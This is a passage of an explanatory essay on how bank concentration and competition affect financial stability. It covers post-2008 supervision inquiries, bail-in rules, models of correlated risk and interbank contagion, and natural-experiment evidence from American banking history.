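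These figures show that Canadian banks depended on public lenders when private ones withdrew, but they don't show that the banks were insolvent. The banks repaid the loans and reported C$27 billion in profits over the period, and the state already bore the default risk on the mortgages the agency bought. Macdonald describes the C$114 billion as a subsidy of about C$3,400 per person, which confuses the size of a loan with its benefit to the borrower. If the banks paid one percentage point less than private lenders would have charged, the subsidy on C$114 billion would be about C$1.1 billion a year. That probably understates the benefit, because private funds were hard to obtain at any price.

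The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2008* called the resilience of the country's financial system exceptional in many respects, and also described the central bank's "exceptional operations" to provide liquidity. Canadian banks came through the crisis with public loans and asset purchases, but without the new state capital that British and Irish banks needed. Australia's government also avoided injecting capital, but it guaranteed deposits and, for a fee, the banks' wholesale debt.

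The economic historians Michael Bordo, Angela Redish and Hugh Rockoff traced Canada's record of banking stability to decisions made in the nineteenth century. Canada gave its national government control over banking and allowed banks to open branches across the country, which produced a few large, diversified banks. The United States kept its banks small and local, and investment banks, money-market funds and other institutions grew up to provide services those banks could not. By 2007, Canadian banks had absorbed most mortgage lending and investment banking, and a single regulator oversaw them. In the United States, much of this business took place outside banks, under several regulators or none.

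The evidence for this account goes back the furthest, to the Depression, when no Canadian bank failed but thousands of American banks did. Canada had no central bank until 1935 and no federal deposit insurance until 1967, so those protections cannot explain the difference. But Canadian output fell about as far as American output, so a country can have a severe slump even if its banks survive.

Like Canada, Britain had a few large banks with national branches that combined mortgage lending with investment banking, and a single regulator had overseen them since 2001. It still had a banking crisis in 2008, so this structure was not sufficient to prevent one. The structure may have helped Canada by bringing most lending within reach of one supervisor, but the supervisor still had to set good rules and enforce them. Canada also limited how large its banks could become, and in 1998 its finance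 minister blocked two mergers among the five largest.

### What supervisors of dominant banks did

Having fewer banks makes supervision easier if the main difficulty is finding out what each bank is doing. The supervisor can assign more staff to each bank and get to know its managers. But a supervisor may be reluctant to punish a bank on which the whole economy depends. Before the crisis, the BIS, an organisation owned by central banks, had published a study of whether mergers were creating firms too big to discipline effectively. Official inquiries after the crisis provide some evidence on this question.

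Britain's regulator, the Financial Services Authority, investigated its own supervision of the Royal Bank of Scotland and reported in 2011. RBS had become one of the largest banks in the world, and in 2007 it led the purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO as markets were deteriorating. RBS had been able to inspect little of ABN AMRO's business beforehand. The regulator found that its supervisors had paid too little attention to capital and liquidity and had done too little to challenge the bank's management. It also blamed sustained political pressure to keep regulation "light touch". Under the stricter definition adopted after the crisis, RBS's capital ratio would have been only about 2% at the end of 2007.

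Patrick Honohan, governor of Ireland's central bank, reported in 2010 that Irish supervisors had been too deferential to banks and too slow to follow up concerns. They paid more attention to whether banks had suitable procedures than to whether the loans were sound. They knew that banks were lending heavily against property but did not enforce existing limits on lending to one sector.

A Special Investigation Commission set up by Iceland's parliament, which also reported in 2010, found that the three banks had grown about twentyfold in seven years while the supervisor had too few staff and did not use the powers it had. The banks had made large loans to their main owners. The supervisor had only three important banks to watch, yet its failure was one of the clearest of the crisis.

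These inquiries looked at countries where banks had failed, so they cannot show how often supervisors of a few large banks do well. Canada's and Australia's supervisors oversaw a similar number of banks and performed better. Canada created its supervisor in 1987 after two banks collapsed, and Australia's became stricter after an inquiry into the 2001 collapse of HIH, a large insurer. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a supervisor's willingness to intervene matters more than how many banks it oversees. Beck and colleagues' comparison of countries also did not support the supervision argument.

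Having few banks also makes a supervisor's mistakes more damaging. If a supervisor of hundreds of small banks misjudges one of them, the loss is usually manageable. British supervisors misjudged RBS, whose assets exceeded the country's annual output.

The standard measure of capital did not help supervisors much either. Ratnovski and Huang quote a *Financial Times* column, according to which the banks that needed intervention had entered the crisis with higher capital ratios than the group average.

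### Capital surcharges and resolution

After the crisis, banks were larger and governments had a clearer record of rescuing them. In the United States, officials supported JPMorgan Chase's purchases of Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Wells Fargo's purchase of Wachovia. The G20 group of large economies then endorsed reforms for systemically important banks, those whose failure could disrupt the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, groups the reforms into higher loss-absorbing capacity, closer supervision and better means of closing a failing bank.

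The first part includes a capital surcharge. Each year the Board publishes a list of about 30 globally important banks, which must hold extra capital of 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets, depending on their size, complexity and links with other banks. The surcharge makes failure less likely, but it probably doesn't cancel the subsidy. If a bank holds an extra £2 of capital for every £100 of risk-weighted assets, and shareholders require a return five percentage points higher than lenders do, the surcharge costs the bank 10 pence a year. The IMF estimated that in 2013 the subsidy saved large British banks 20 to 60 pence on every £100 of liabilities, which are usually much larger than risk-weighted assets.

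The second change affects who pays if a large bank fails anyway. Before the crisis, the authorities could put a failing bank into ordinary bankruptcy, which might disrupt payments and lending, or rescue it with public money. Resolution rules also let them impose the losses on shareholders and certain bondholders while the bank stays open, which is known as bail-in.

Suppose a bank has £13 of equity and £8 of bail-in debt for every £100 of risk-weighted assets. If it loses £11, it has £2 of equity left, too little for others to trust it. The authorities can then write down the old shares and turn the £8 of debt into new ones, which raises the bank's equity to £10 and gives its former bondholders most of the shares. Without the bail-in debt, taxpayers might have had to provide the £8. Banks on the Board's list generally need equity and bail-in debt equal to at least 18% of risk-weighted assets,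 in addition to their capital buffers.

Bail-in is meant to restore bondholders' incentive to charge risky banks more, which an implicit guarantee removes. But this works only if bondholders believe that the authorities would impose losses on them in a crisis, when doing so might frighten the bondholders of every other bank. Governments still face the temptation they faced in 1984, because a rescue may be the less harmful choice once a large bank is failing.

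The Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded that the reforms had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk without material side effects, though some gaps remained. It judged that banks had become more resilient and easier to resolve, and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. The higher funding costs that Berndt and colleagues found are consistent with this.

The evidence on capital is stronger than the evidence on resolution. Banks entered the COVID-19 pandemic with much more capital than they had in 2008, but the pandemic was not a clean test of whether that capital was enough, because government support for households and firms kept many loans from defaulting. The Board acknowledged that the authorities had resolved few banks in the previous decade, so it relied on indirect evidence, such as what investors seemed to expect. When Credit Suisse became the first bank on the Board's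 list to fail after the reforms, in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS instead of carrying out the resolution plan they had prepared.

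## Correlated risk and contagion among banks, 2000–2015

Capital surcharges and resolution plans deal with one failing bank at a time. In 2008 many banks got into trouble together because they had bought similar assets, lent to each other and relied on the same lenders. Economists, who had begun studying these connections some years earlier, found that a change can make each bank safer but also make it more likely that all of them fail at once. The Z-score does not measure this risk because it is calculated separately for each bank.

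### Two banks and two assets

In *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (2010), Wagner showed this with a model of two banks and two assets. Suppose each asset is equally likely to end up worth any amount between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and a bank fails if its portfolio is worth less than 0.1.

If each bank holds one asset, each fails with probability 10%. Both fail with probability 10% × 10%, or 1%, and at least one fails with probability 19%.

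Now suppose the banks swap half of their assets, so that each holds half of both. Each fails if the two assets together are worth less than 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 / 2, or 2%, one fifth of what it was before. But the portfolios are now identical, so the banks always fail together, and the probability that both fail has doubled from 1% to 2%.

A merger has the same effect. The merged bank holds both assets and fails if they are worth less than 0.2 in total, so the whole system fails with probability 2%. In half of these cases both assets are worth less than 0.1, and two specialised banks would have failed too. In the other half, only one asset is worth less than 0.1. A separate bank holding the better asset would have survived, but losses on the worse asset bring down the merged bank.

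In this model, concentration makes failures rarer but total failure more likely. *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) extended the model to banks that swap different shares of their assets. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example.

| Share of each portfolio held in the other bank's asset | Each bank fails | At least one fails | Both fail | Correlation between the two portfolios |
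|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 19% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 10% | 1.1% | 0.22 |
| 25% | 2.7% | 4% | 1.3% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1 |

A bank that puts a quarter of its money into the other asset gets most of the available safety, while adding only a third as many joint failures as an equal split would. Whether it should diversify further depends on how much worse it is for both banks to fail than for one. Suppose each failure costs the country £1 billion, and a joint failure costs extra because no bank is left to lend or to take over the other's customers. If the extra cost is zero, an equal split is cheapest. If it is £3 billion, each bank should hold a third of its portfolio in the other's asset, and if it is £8 billion, a quarter. Above £80 billion, the banks should not diversify at all. Wagner similarly concluded that the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily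 low.

A merger rules out intermediate arrangements because the merged bank owns everything. But if the only alternative is two fully specialised banks, the merger still costs less unless the extra cost of a joint failure is more than 16 times the cost of a single failure. The model is therefore a weaker argument against mergers than the doubled probability of joint failure suggests.

The result also depends on counting only the failure of every bank as a crisis. Suppose there are ten banks and ten unrelated assets of the same kind. If each bank holds a different asset, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If every bank holds a tenth of each asset, they fail together, and the chance is about one in 3.6 million, which is far higher but still negligible. But the chance that at least three of the ten specialised banks fail is 7%, and many countries would call that a crisis. This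 may be why Beck and colleagues, who suspected that banks in concentrated systems were better diversified, found fewer crises in those systems. Real assets are never unrelated, though, and diversifying within a country does not protect a bank from a national recession.

Cadenas and colleagues object instead that banks and regulators usually measure risk by value at risk, the loss that a bank will exceed only with some small probability, rather than by the probability of joint failure. At a probability of 1%, a specialised bank in the example has a value at risk of 0.09, because there is a 1% chance that its asset will be worth less than 0.01. If the banks split their assets equally, each has a value at risk of about 0.03. By this measure diversification also makes the system safer, so a regulator would ask diversified banks for less capital, whereas Wagner's argument implies that they should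 hold more.

Value at risk adds up losses without regard to which banks survive, so it does not distinguish a system in which one bank has failed and the other can take over its customers from one in which both have failed. By accepting value at risk as a basis for some capital requirements since the mid-1990s, regulators may have encouraged the kind of diversification that Wagner warned about.

### Why banks come to hold the same risks

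Banks have a common exposure if they hold the same assets or rely on the same supplier or method, so that one shock hits all of them. They can acquire one without swapping assets, by expanding into the same new lines of business. Each bank then becomes more diversified but also more like the others. Wagner (2008), in *The homogenization of the financial system and financial crises*, argued that large banks had done this by moving beyond their traditional activities, and that this could make them less stable despite the gains from diversification.

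Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued in 2009 that the global financial system had become more fragile before the crisis because it had grown more complex and more homogeneous. In a 2011 article in *Nature*, he and the ecologist Robert May compared banks with species in an ecosystem and warned that diversification can reduce each bank's own risk while making the whole system more likely to collapse.

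*Back to the basics in banking?* (2010) compares how hard extreme events hit different banks. Banks that earned more from activities other than lending were more exposed, while smaller banks and those with more capital withstood these events better. Combining many financial activities in one institution did not make the banking system more stable. This goes against the idea that large banks make the system safer because they are more diversified, though a bank's size is hard to separate from its range of activities.

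Small banks can have a common exposure too, as the American thrifts did when interest rates rose around 1980.

Banks may even have a reason to seek out the same risks, as Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) argue in *Too many to fail*. If only a few banks fail, the surviving banks can buy them, but if many fail, there are too few buyers, and the regulator's best remaining option is to rescue some or all of the failed banks. Banks can anticipate this, so each has an incentive to fail at the same time as the others, which Acharya and Yorulmazer call herding.

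Suppose each of two banks has a 10% chance of failing. If both fail, a rescue leaves each bank's owners with a bank worth £10. If only one fails, the other buys it and makes a profit of £4. When the banks hold unrelated assets, each has a 1% chance of failing alongside the other, worth 10p to its owners, and a 9% chance of surviving while the other fails, worth 36p, for a total of 46p. When they hold the same assets, they always fail together, so each has a 10% chance of a rescue, worth £1. Both banks therefore prefer to hold the same assets.

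The regulator could prevent this by refusing all rescues, but the threat is hard to believe because refusing after both banks had failed would leave the country without a bank. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because the regulator will want to abandon it when the time comes.

In a 2004 version of the paper, Acharya and Yorulmazer suggested two ways to reduce banks' incentive to hold the same assets. The regulator could let surviving banks buy failed ones at a discount, which makes survival more profitable, or take a stake in the banks it rescues, which makes rescue less profitable. In the example, if the state takes 70% of a rescued bank, the owners' share is worth £3. Holding the same assets is then worth 30p and holding unrelated ones 39p, so the banks prefer unrelated assets.

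Acharya and Yorulmazer found that small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large ones. This makes sense if a large bank can expect a rescue even when it fails alone, while a small bank can expect one only if others fail with it. Breaking up large banks would not necessarily end the implicit guarantee, because the state might still have to rescue the smaller banks that replaced them if they all took the same risks.

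### How losses spread through loans between banks

Banks also fail together because they lend to each other. If one cannot repay, its lenders lose money and may be unable to repay their own debts, a process called contagion. In 2000 Allen and Gale compared patterns of lending between banks and found that dense connections make a system safer, because a failed bank's losses are divided among more creditors. Other economists modelled contagion as an epidemic, in which more connections lead to more infections.

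Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that either view can be right, depending on the size of the initial loss. In their model, each of n banks normally earns a from its investments and owes v to depositors and others whom it has to pay first. It also owes money to other banks, which owe it the same amount in total. One bank then earns less than usual by an amount ε. If it cannot pay everyone, it pays its depositors first and shares whatever is left among the banks it owes. The pattern of lending that spreads losses least changes when ε passes the threshold

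ε* = n × (a − v).

Here a − v is the money a bank has left after paying its depositors, so the threshold is the total of this money across all banks in the system.

Suppose there are ten banks, and each earns £52 and owes £50 to its depositors and £50 to other banks. Each has £2 to spare, so the threshold is their combined £20. The table shows what happens if one bank loses £15 or £25. In a ring, each bank owes its entire £50 of interbank debt to the next bank. In a complete network, each owes an equal amount to every other bank. In the last row, the banks form two separate groups of five, and each bank owes an equal amount to every other bank in its group.

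| Pattern of lending | Banks that fail after a £15 loss | Depositors' losses | Banks that fail after a £25 loss | Depositors' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 7 | £0 | 10 | £5 |
| Complete network | 1 | £0 | 10 | £5 |
| Two separate groups | 5 | £5 | 5 | £15 |

In the ring, a bank that loses £15 uses up its own £2 and underpays the next bank by £13. That bank uses up its £2 and underpays the next by £11, and so on until the eighth bank absorbs the remaining £1. In the complete network, the other nine banks share the £13 shortfall. Each loses £1.44, less than the £2 it can absorb, so none of them fails.

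A £25 loss is more than all ten banks can absorb together, so in a complete network it spreads to every bank and all of them fail. If the banks are split into two separate groups of five, the group without the loss is unharmed, but only £10 of spare money is available to absorb it, so depositors lose £15 instead of £5. Separation therefore protects other banks partly at the expense of depositors, or of the state if it insures them.

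Haldane suggested in 2009 that densely connected financial networks might be "robust-yet-fragile", absorbing small shocks but spreading large ones. Acemoglu and colleagues confirmed this in their model, and also found that a system becomes more fragile if all banks borrow more from each other, whatever the pattern of lending. They compare weakly connected groups of banks to the old American system of small local banks, which had few ties between regions. That system contained losses that began in one place, but it gave little protection in the 1930s, when the Depression hit banks in every region.

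In the main version of the model all banks are the same size, so it does not test the effect of concentration directly, but the threshold formula gives some indication. In the example, the system has £20 to spare, which is 38% of one bank's earnings. If the ten banks merge in pairs, the system still has £20 to spare, but this is only 19% of each merged bank's earnings, so a smaller proportional loss at one bank is enough to bring down the whole system. The merged banks might suffer large proportional losses less often, but only if the banks that merged had different risks.

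The model also suggests that size alone does not identify the most dangerous banks. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the distance between banks by how exposed each is to trouble at the other, directly or indirectly. When a large loss hits one bank, all banks within a certain distance of it fail. The bank closest to all the others may therefore be "too-interconnected-to-fail", and the usual measures of importance in a network may not identify it.

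Haldane proposed that regulators focus on "super-spreaders", as epidemiologists do when they vaccinate the people most likely to pass on a disease. He also wanted banks to do more netting, which cancels debts that offset each other. Every bank in the example owes other banks as much as they owe it, so complete netting would cancel all the loans between them. A £25 loss would then bring down only one bank, but its depositors would lose £23.

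### Runs by other banks

Contagion can also pass from lenders to borrowers. Gai, Haldane and Kapadia (2011), in *Complexity, concentration and contagion*, modelled this using repos, which are short-term loans backed by collateral such as bonds. Lenders protect themselves by lending less than the collateral is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. If the haircut on £100 of bonds rises from 5% to 20%, a bank that could borrow £95 against them can now borrow only £80. It has to find £15 quickly, and the easiest way may be to stop lending to other banks. Those banks then have to find money too, and may do the same.

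Gai and colleagues showed that this process can produce a collapse like that of interbank lending in 2007 and 2008, even if it does not begin with an insolvent bank. They found that greater complexity and concentration in the network may make such a crisis worse. This is plausible because a large bank lends to many others, and if it stops, they all lose funding at once. Tougher liquidity rules would help, since a bank that already holds enough cash does not have to withdraw it from others.

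*Size and complexity in model financial systems* (Arinaminpathy, Kapadia and May, 2012) combines three forms of contagion, which spread through cash hoarding, defaults and asset prices. When a bank in trouble sells assets quickly, their price falls, and other banks that hold the same assets lose money, even if there are no loans between the banks. This makes common exposures more dangerous, because a bank can lose money on assets that would have been sound if held to maturity.

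All of these are simplified models, and none of them can show how often contagion of each kind occurs.

### Evidence from share prices

De Nicolo and Kwast (2001), in *Systemic Risk and Financial Consolidation*, examined whether mergers had made American banks more likely to get into trouble together. They took the share prices of 22 of the largest and most complex American banking groups from 1988 to 1999 and measured how closely each pair's weekly returns moved together over a year. The average correlation rose from 0.41 in 1989–1995 to 0.56 in 1996–1999, whereas another study had found that correlations between American shares in general had tended to fall since the 1960s.

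The correlation between two banks can rise just because markets become more volatile, even if their underlying relationship has not changed. De Nicolo and Kwast therefore repeated the test with a statistical model that allows for changing volatility. Correlation rose significantly in 47% of bank pairs and fell significantly in 3%.

The 22 banks' share of all American bank assets doubled over the same period, from 34% to 69%. De Nicolo and Kwast estimated that a 10% increase in the combined market share of two banks raised the correlation between them by 1.1%. By this estimate, a doubling of market share would have raised the average correlation only from 0.41 to about 0.44, roughly a fifth of the actual increase. The timing doesn't fit well either, because the correlations jumped in 1996 and stayed high, while the estimated effect of consolidation fell to zero by the beginning of 1997 and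 was negative for most of the rest of the decade.

De Nicolo and Kwast accept that other factors must have contributed. One may be that banks' businesses were becoming more alike even without mergers. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.67 among traditional banks that took deposits and made loans, but only from 0.47 to 0.55 among those most active in trading. Market share had a slightly larger effect on the correlation between banks of different types, which fits the idea that consolidation made different kinds of banks more alike. The banks had also become more closely connected through short-term loans and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else).

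A later version of the paper, *Systemic Risk and Financial Consolidation* (2002), reports that the trend remained after removing the effects of diversification. Diversification makes two banks' shares more correlated even if the banks have no connection with each other, because a diversified bank's shares follow the market more closely.

Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2014), in *How does competition affect bank systemic risk?*, studied the competition individual banks faced instead of mergers. Banks that faced more competition were less co-dependent, meaning their risk moved less closely with the risk of other banks. They concluded that competition encourages banks to take more diversified risks, which makes the system less fragile. "Diversified" here seems to mean that banks differ from each other, whereas in Wagner's model it means that each bank holds a bit of everything.

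This result supports the concentration–fragility view, but it does not contradict the finding by Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens that banks with more market power had higher Z-scores. Market power might make each bank less likely to fail but make banks more likely to fail together, as diversification does in the two-bank example. Neither study shows which effect is larger, which a country would need to know when choosing its banking policy.

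Anginer and colleagues found that more competition went with less co-dependence among banks, and recessions probably do not explain this result. A recession reduces banks' profit margins, which can look like stronger competition, and also makes their risks move together, so it would make competition seem to increase co-dependence. But few others had tested the question, and Leroy and Lucotte knew of no other study of bank competition that had taken systemic risk into account.

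### What share prices miss

Researchers have also built measures of how much each bank matters to the system. *How U.S. Bank M&A Affect Systemic Risk* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), a summary of research on mergers, distinguishes a bank's exposure to a crisis from its contribution to one. Marginal expected shortfall (MES) measures exposure as the average loss on a bank's shares on the market's worst days. ΔCoVaR measures contribution as the rise in the whole financial system's value at risk when one bank is in distress.

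A third measure, SRISK, estimates how much capital a bank would lack in a severe market fall. Suppose a bank has £92 of debt and its shares, worth £10, would lose half their value in such a fall. It would then have £5 of capital and £97 of assets. If it needs capital of 8% of assets, or £7.76, its SRISK is £2.76. If two such banks merge, the buyer's SRISK doubles to £5.52 even if their risks haven't changed. Researchers who study mergers therefore also divide SRISK by the market value of the bank's shares to remove the effect of size.

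MES and ΔCoVaR rely entirely on share prices, and SRISK relies on them in part. Share prices are useful because they are available every day and reflect the judgement of people with money at stake. But the correlation between two banks' shares in ordinary times is a poor guide to whether the banks would fail together. In the two-bank example, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.60 increases the probability of joint failure only from 1% to 1.3%. In the complete network, a £5 loss at one bank costs each of the others 33p, while a £25 loss makes them all fail. Share prices from years with only small losses would give little warning of that collapse.

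Share prices also reflect only what investors believe. Before 2007 few investors expected losses on highly rated mortgage securities, so those securities could not have made banks' share prices fall together until the losses became apparent. If investors expect the state to rescue a large bank, its shares may fall less in a crisis than its losses would justify. The size of this distortion is uncertain because a rescue can protect a bank's creditors and still leave its shareholders with almost nothing, as at Continental Illinois.

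Measures based on share prices leave out banks without traded shares, including many small, cooperative and state-owned ones. Supervisors can avoid this problem by collecting data on what banks owe each other. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Mapping the Australian Banking System Network* (2013) describes an approximate map of exposures between the country's deposit-taking institutions, which include credit unions as well as banks. But a map of loans between banks does not show their common exposures, such as when two banks that have never lent to each other depend on the same housing market.

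## Natural experiments on bank competition, 2006–2024

Comparisons across countries could not show whether competition changed banks' safety or safety changed competition. In *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck explain that a prosperous town attracts new banks and also borrows more, so seeing many banks and fast-growing loans there doesn't show that the banks caused the growth. The same problem arises in studying safety, because banks may choose to enter a market that is already stable.

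The ideal test would make it easier to open a bank in some markets, chosen at random. No government has done that, but some laws have come close by accident, creating what economists call natural experiments. If a law makes entry easier in some places than in others, for reasons unrelated to how risky the banks there are, competition is the most likely explanation for any later difference in bank failures.

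### A rule about towns of 6,000 people

Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, found such a law in the National Banking Era, which ran from the Civil War to the founding of the Federal Reserve in 1913. Investors needed at least $50,000 of capital to open a national (federally chartered) bank in a town of up to 6,000 people and at least $100,000 in a larger one. Unlike a modern capital requirement, the minimum was a fixed sum, so it raised the cost of entry without limiting how much a bank could borrow. The higher minimum was a serious obstacle, since national banks in towns of about 6,000 people had average assets of little more than $400,000, and over two-thirds of new banks opened with exactly the minimum.

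The law took a town's population from the latest census, so the minimum could change only once in ten years. It also applied only to new banks. When a town passed 6,000, its existing banks could keep the same capital, and the only change for them was that a new rival needed more capital to open. Charlotte, North Carolina, had 4,473 people in the 1870 census and 7,094 in the 1880 census, so its banks gained this protection in the 1880s.

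The period had other advantages for researchers. There was no central bank or deposit insurance, so bankers had little reason to expect a rescue. Each national bank could have only one office, so each town was more or less a separate market, and a bank could not diversify by opening branches elsewhere.

Carlson and colleagues collected the yearly balance sheets of every national bank from 1867 to 1904 and used the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890. In a 2019 draft, they describe a sample of about 1,700 towns that had at least one national bank and started below the threshold. Of these, 285 crossed it. More than 95% of the towns in the sample had only one or two national banks.

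Larger towns differ from smaller ones in many ways, so the researchers used a regression discontinuity design. They fitted separate trend lines to towns below and above 6,000 people, gave more weight to towns near the threshold or left out distant ones, and measured the gap between the lines at 6,000. A town of 6,100 should be much like a town of 5,900 apart from the price of opening a bank. Towns with 5,000 to 6,000 people resembled those with 6,000 to 7,000 in their number of banks, railway access and past growth in lending, with one clear difference: the smaller towns were in counties with more farms.

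### What happened when entry became harder

The higher minimum kept banks out. Over the following decade, towns just above the threshold gained 0.21 to 0.27 fewer national banks than towns just below it. Investors could have avoided the rule by opening a state-chartered bank, but the researchers found no significant change in how many did.

Loans at existing banks in the protected towns grew by 12 to 15 percentage points less over the decade, when average growth was about 27%. The gap was just as large in towns where no bank had entered, and it appeared soon after the census, before many rivals could have opened. Banks in towns where entry was cheap therefore seem to have lent more to discourage newcomers. This is direct evidence that competition can change while concentration stays the same.

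The extra lending coincided with more economic activity. Counties with protected towns had lower farm output and farm values per person ten years after the census. They also had less manufacturing capital per person, but only after 1880.

Protected banks were safer. They held more equity relative to their assets and loans, had less seized collateral on their books, and were about 8 percentage points less likely to fail in the decade after the census. The size of that last effect is uncertain, though all three versions of the paper agree on its direction. Eight points is twice the average failure rate of 4% given in the 2019 draft, so the estimate could be right only if banks just below the threshold failed much more often than most. The 2019 draft put the effect at 5 points. A 2018 draft, in which Carlson and colleagues used only the 1880 census, found that protected banks were about one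 point less likely to fail around the Panic of 1893, when the average failure rate was 2.1%.

These results support the franchise-value argument in a setting where deposit insurance could not have caused the moral hazard. Easier entry led banks to take more risk even though shareholders had more to lose than they do now. Equity was about a third of the average bank's assets, and if a national bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and owe up to the book value of their shares on top of it.

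These results are harder to reconcile with the risk-shifting effect. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, adding a bank to a very concentrated market usually makes failure less likely. But most of these towns had one or two national banks, and easier entry made failure more likely. One reason may be that the banks competed by expanding quickly, which can mean lending to worse borrowers as well as lending at lower rates. The results do not show what would happen in a modern system, where banks have many branches and supervisors limit their leverage. They also concern individual banks in small towns, and a town could lose its only bank without a national crisis.

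The Adam Smith Institute's *Whoda thunk it a free market in banking means more competition* describes a 2013 working paper by Philipp Ager and Fabrizio Spargoli on the "free banking" laws that American states passed between 1837 and 1863 to make it easier to open a bank. The laws led to more competition, more bank failures and probably faster growth.

### Checking the results

Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on “The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability”*, reran Carlson and colleagues' analysis for the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research. They reproduced every result except the size of some estimates in one table, a discrepancy they traced to an error in the code. They then varied the choices made in the original analysis.

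The treatment of extreme values mattered most. Carlson and colleagues had usually replaced the most extreme 1% of values at each end with less extreme ones. The effect on lending was slightly larger when Calef and colleagues left the original values in, but it shrank and mostly lost statistical significance when they deleted the extreme values. The effect therefore depends to some extent on a few banks with unusually fast or slow growth.

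Adding controls for the growth of local manufacturing and farming reduced the effect on entry to between 0.13 and 0.19 banks, and most of the estimates lost significance. But the statistical method then used a narrower range of towns, and in one version the number of towns below the threshold fell from 441 to 142. Calef and colleagues point out that a discontinuity design should not need many controls, and that a check is less informative if it discards most of the data. The jump at the threshold also reversed in some of their plots when they used only towns of 5,000 to 7,000 people and fitted curves instead of straight lines.

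Calef and colleagues judged the findings mostly robust, and the abstract of *A comment on "Effects of Banking Competition"* (2024) similarly describes them as "mostly stable, but sometimes sensitive" to the choice of sample and controls. Only 285 towns crossed the threshold and few banks failed, so the experiment is better evidence that competition increased risk than of how large the increase was.

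### Branch banking in the Depression

American states had different rules on bank branches during the bank failures of the early 1930s. Economists have found that states which allowed branches had lower failure rates, but that individual banks with branches were more likely to fail.

In *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, Carlson and Mitchener (2006) offered an explanation that fits both findings. Using data on national banks in the 1920s and 1930s, they showed that branch banking increased competition and forced weak banks out of business, which made the banking system stronger even though the branch banks themselves were not stronger.

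Suppose a state has 100 local banks. In a depression, 20 weak ones would each have a 50% chance of failing and the other 80 a 10% chance, so 18 would fail on average. A second state starts with the same local banks, but five branch banks enter before the depression, and 16 of the weak local banks close or are sold. Of the 84 local banks left, 10 would fail on average. Even if each branch bank has a 20% chance of failing, the second state would lose an average of only 11 of its 89 banks, or 12%.

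According to Carlson and Mitchener, this effect of competition contributed more to stability than spreading loans over a wider area did. That qualifies the usual account of Canada's record, which gives much of the credit to diversification through nationwide branches. In a later paper, *Branch Banking as a Device for Discipline* (2009), they found that banks facing a large, diversified entrant either left the market or became more efficient, which helped them survive the Depression.

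The findings for the two periods can both be right. A nineteenth-century bank faced the threat of another small bank with a single office, and could respond by lending more freely. A bank in the 1920s might face a competitor with many offices and lower costs, so it had to improve or leave. The timing of exits also matters, because weak banks that leave in good years, when others can buy them or their depositors can be repaid, are not there to fail in a depression.

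### The removal of American branching limits

For most of the twentieth century, each American state kept out banks from other states, and many also restricted branches within the state. In 1982, states began to admit out-of-state bank holding companies, with a few admitting them from any state and most through agreements with particular states. The federal Riegle–Neal Act removed most of the remaining barriers to interstate takeovers in 1995. Because states opened at different times, economists could compare banks already exposed to new competitors with banks that were not.

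Studies of US bank deregulation reached opposite conclusions about stability. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found that lifting branching restrictions made the banking system safer. Their earlier work suggested that the threat of takeover led managers to make better lending decisions. Martin Goetz's *Competition and Bank Stability* (2018) also found that easier entry made banks more stable, with higher profits and better assets. Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin found that easier entry made banks riskier.

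Jiang and colleagues measured the competition each bank holding company faced in each year. A state might admit banks from one neighbour and not another, though earlier studies had often treated each state as either open or closed. For each of a company's banks, they identified the states whose banks could enter, and gave more weight to nearby states because distant banks find it harder to set up and manage a subsidiary. They then averaged across the company's banks, weighting each by its assets. When Wyoming opened to Montana, for example, a bank in Sheridan, in northern Wyoming, faced more new competition than one in Cheyenne, in the south.

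This let them compare companies based in the same state in the same year. A recession or a new state tax would affect both the Sheridan bank and the Cheyenne bank, so it could not easily explain why one became riskier than the other.

They measured risk mainly by how much a company's share price moved, because bad loans can take years to appear in a bank's accounts. Corbae and Levine (2024), in *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*, repeated this test with 1,994 yearly observations of American bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. A company at the 75th percentile of exposure to competition had a franchise value about 50% lower, and a share price about 50% more volatile, than one at the 25th percentile.

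Those percentages are approximate because the estimates are in logarithms. An exact conversion gives a fall of about 40% in franchise value and a rise of about 72% in volatility. The fall is presumably in the value of the shares, since a 40% fall in asset value would make almost any bank insolvent.

Much of the rise in volatility could follow automatically from the fall in value. Suppose a bank's shares are worth £10 and its assets typically gain or lose 10p in a day, so the shares move by 1%. If competition cuts the shares' value to £6, the same 10p moves them by 1.7%. Volatility has risen by two-thirds without the bank making any riskier loans. The bank is closer to insolvency, as in Arping's model, but it may not have chosen to take more risk. Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence of such a choice, finding that banks exposed to more competition lent more to unprofitable firms and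 firms close to default.

The disagreement with Goetz may come partly from measuring different outcomes. Profits and asset quality describe the loans a bank has already made, while share prices also reflect investors' expectations. A bank that becomes more efficient could report better results for several years while its future profits, and therefore its franchise value, shrink.

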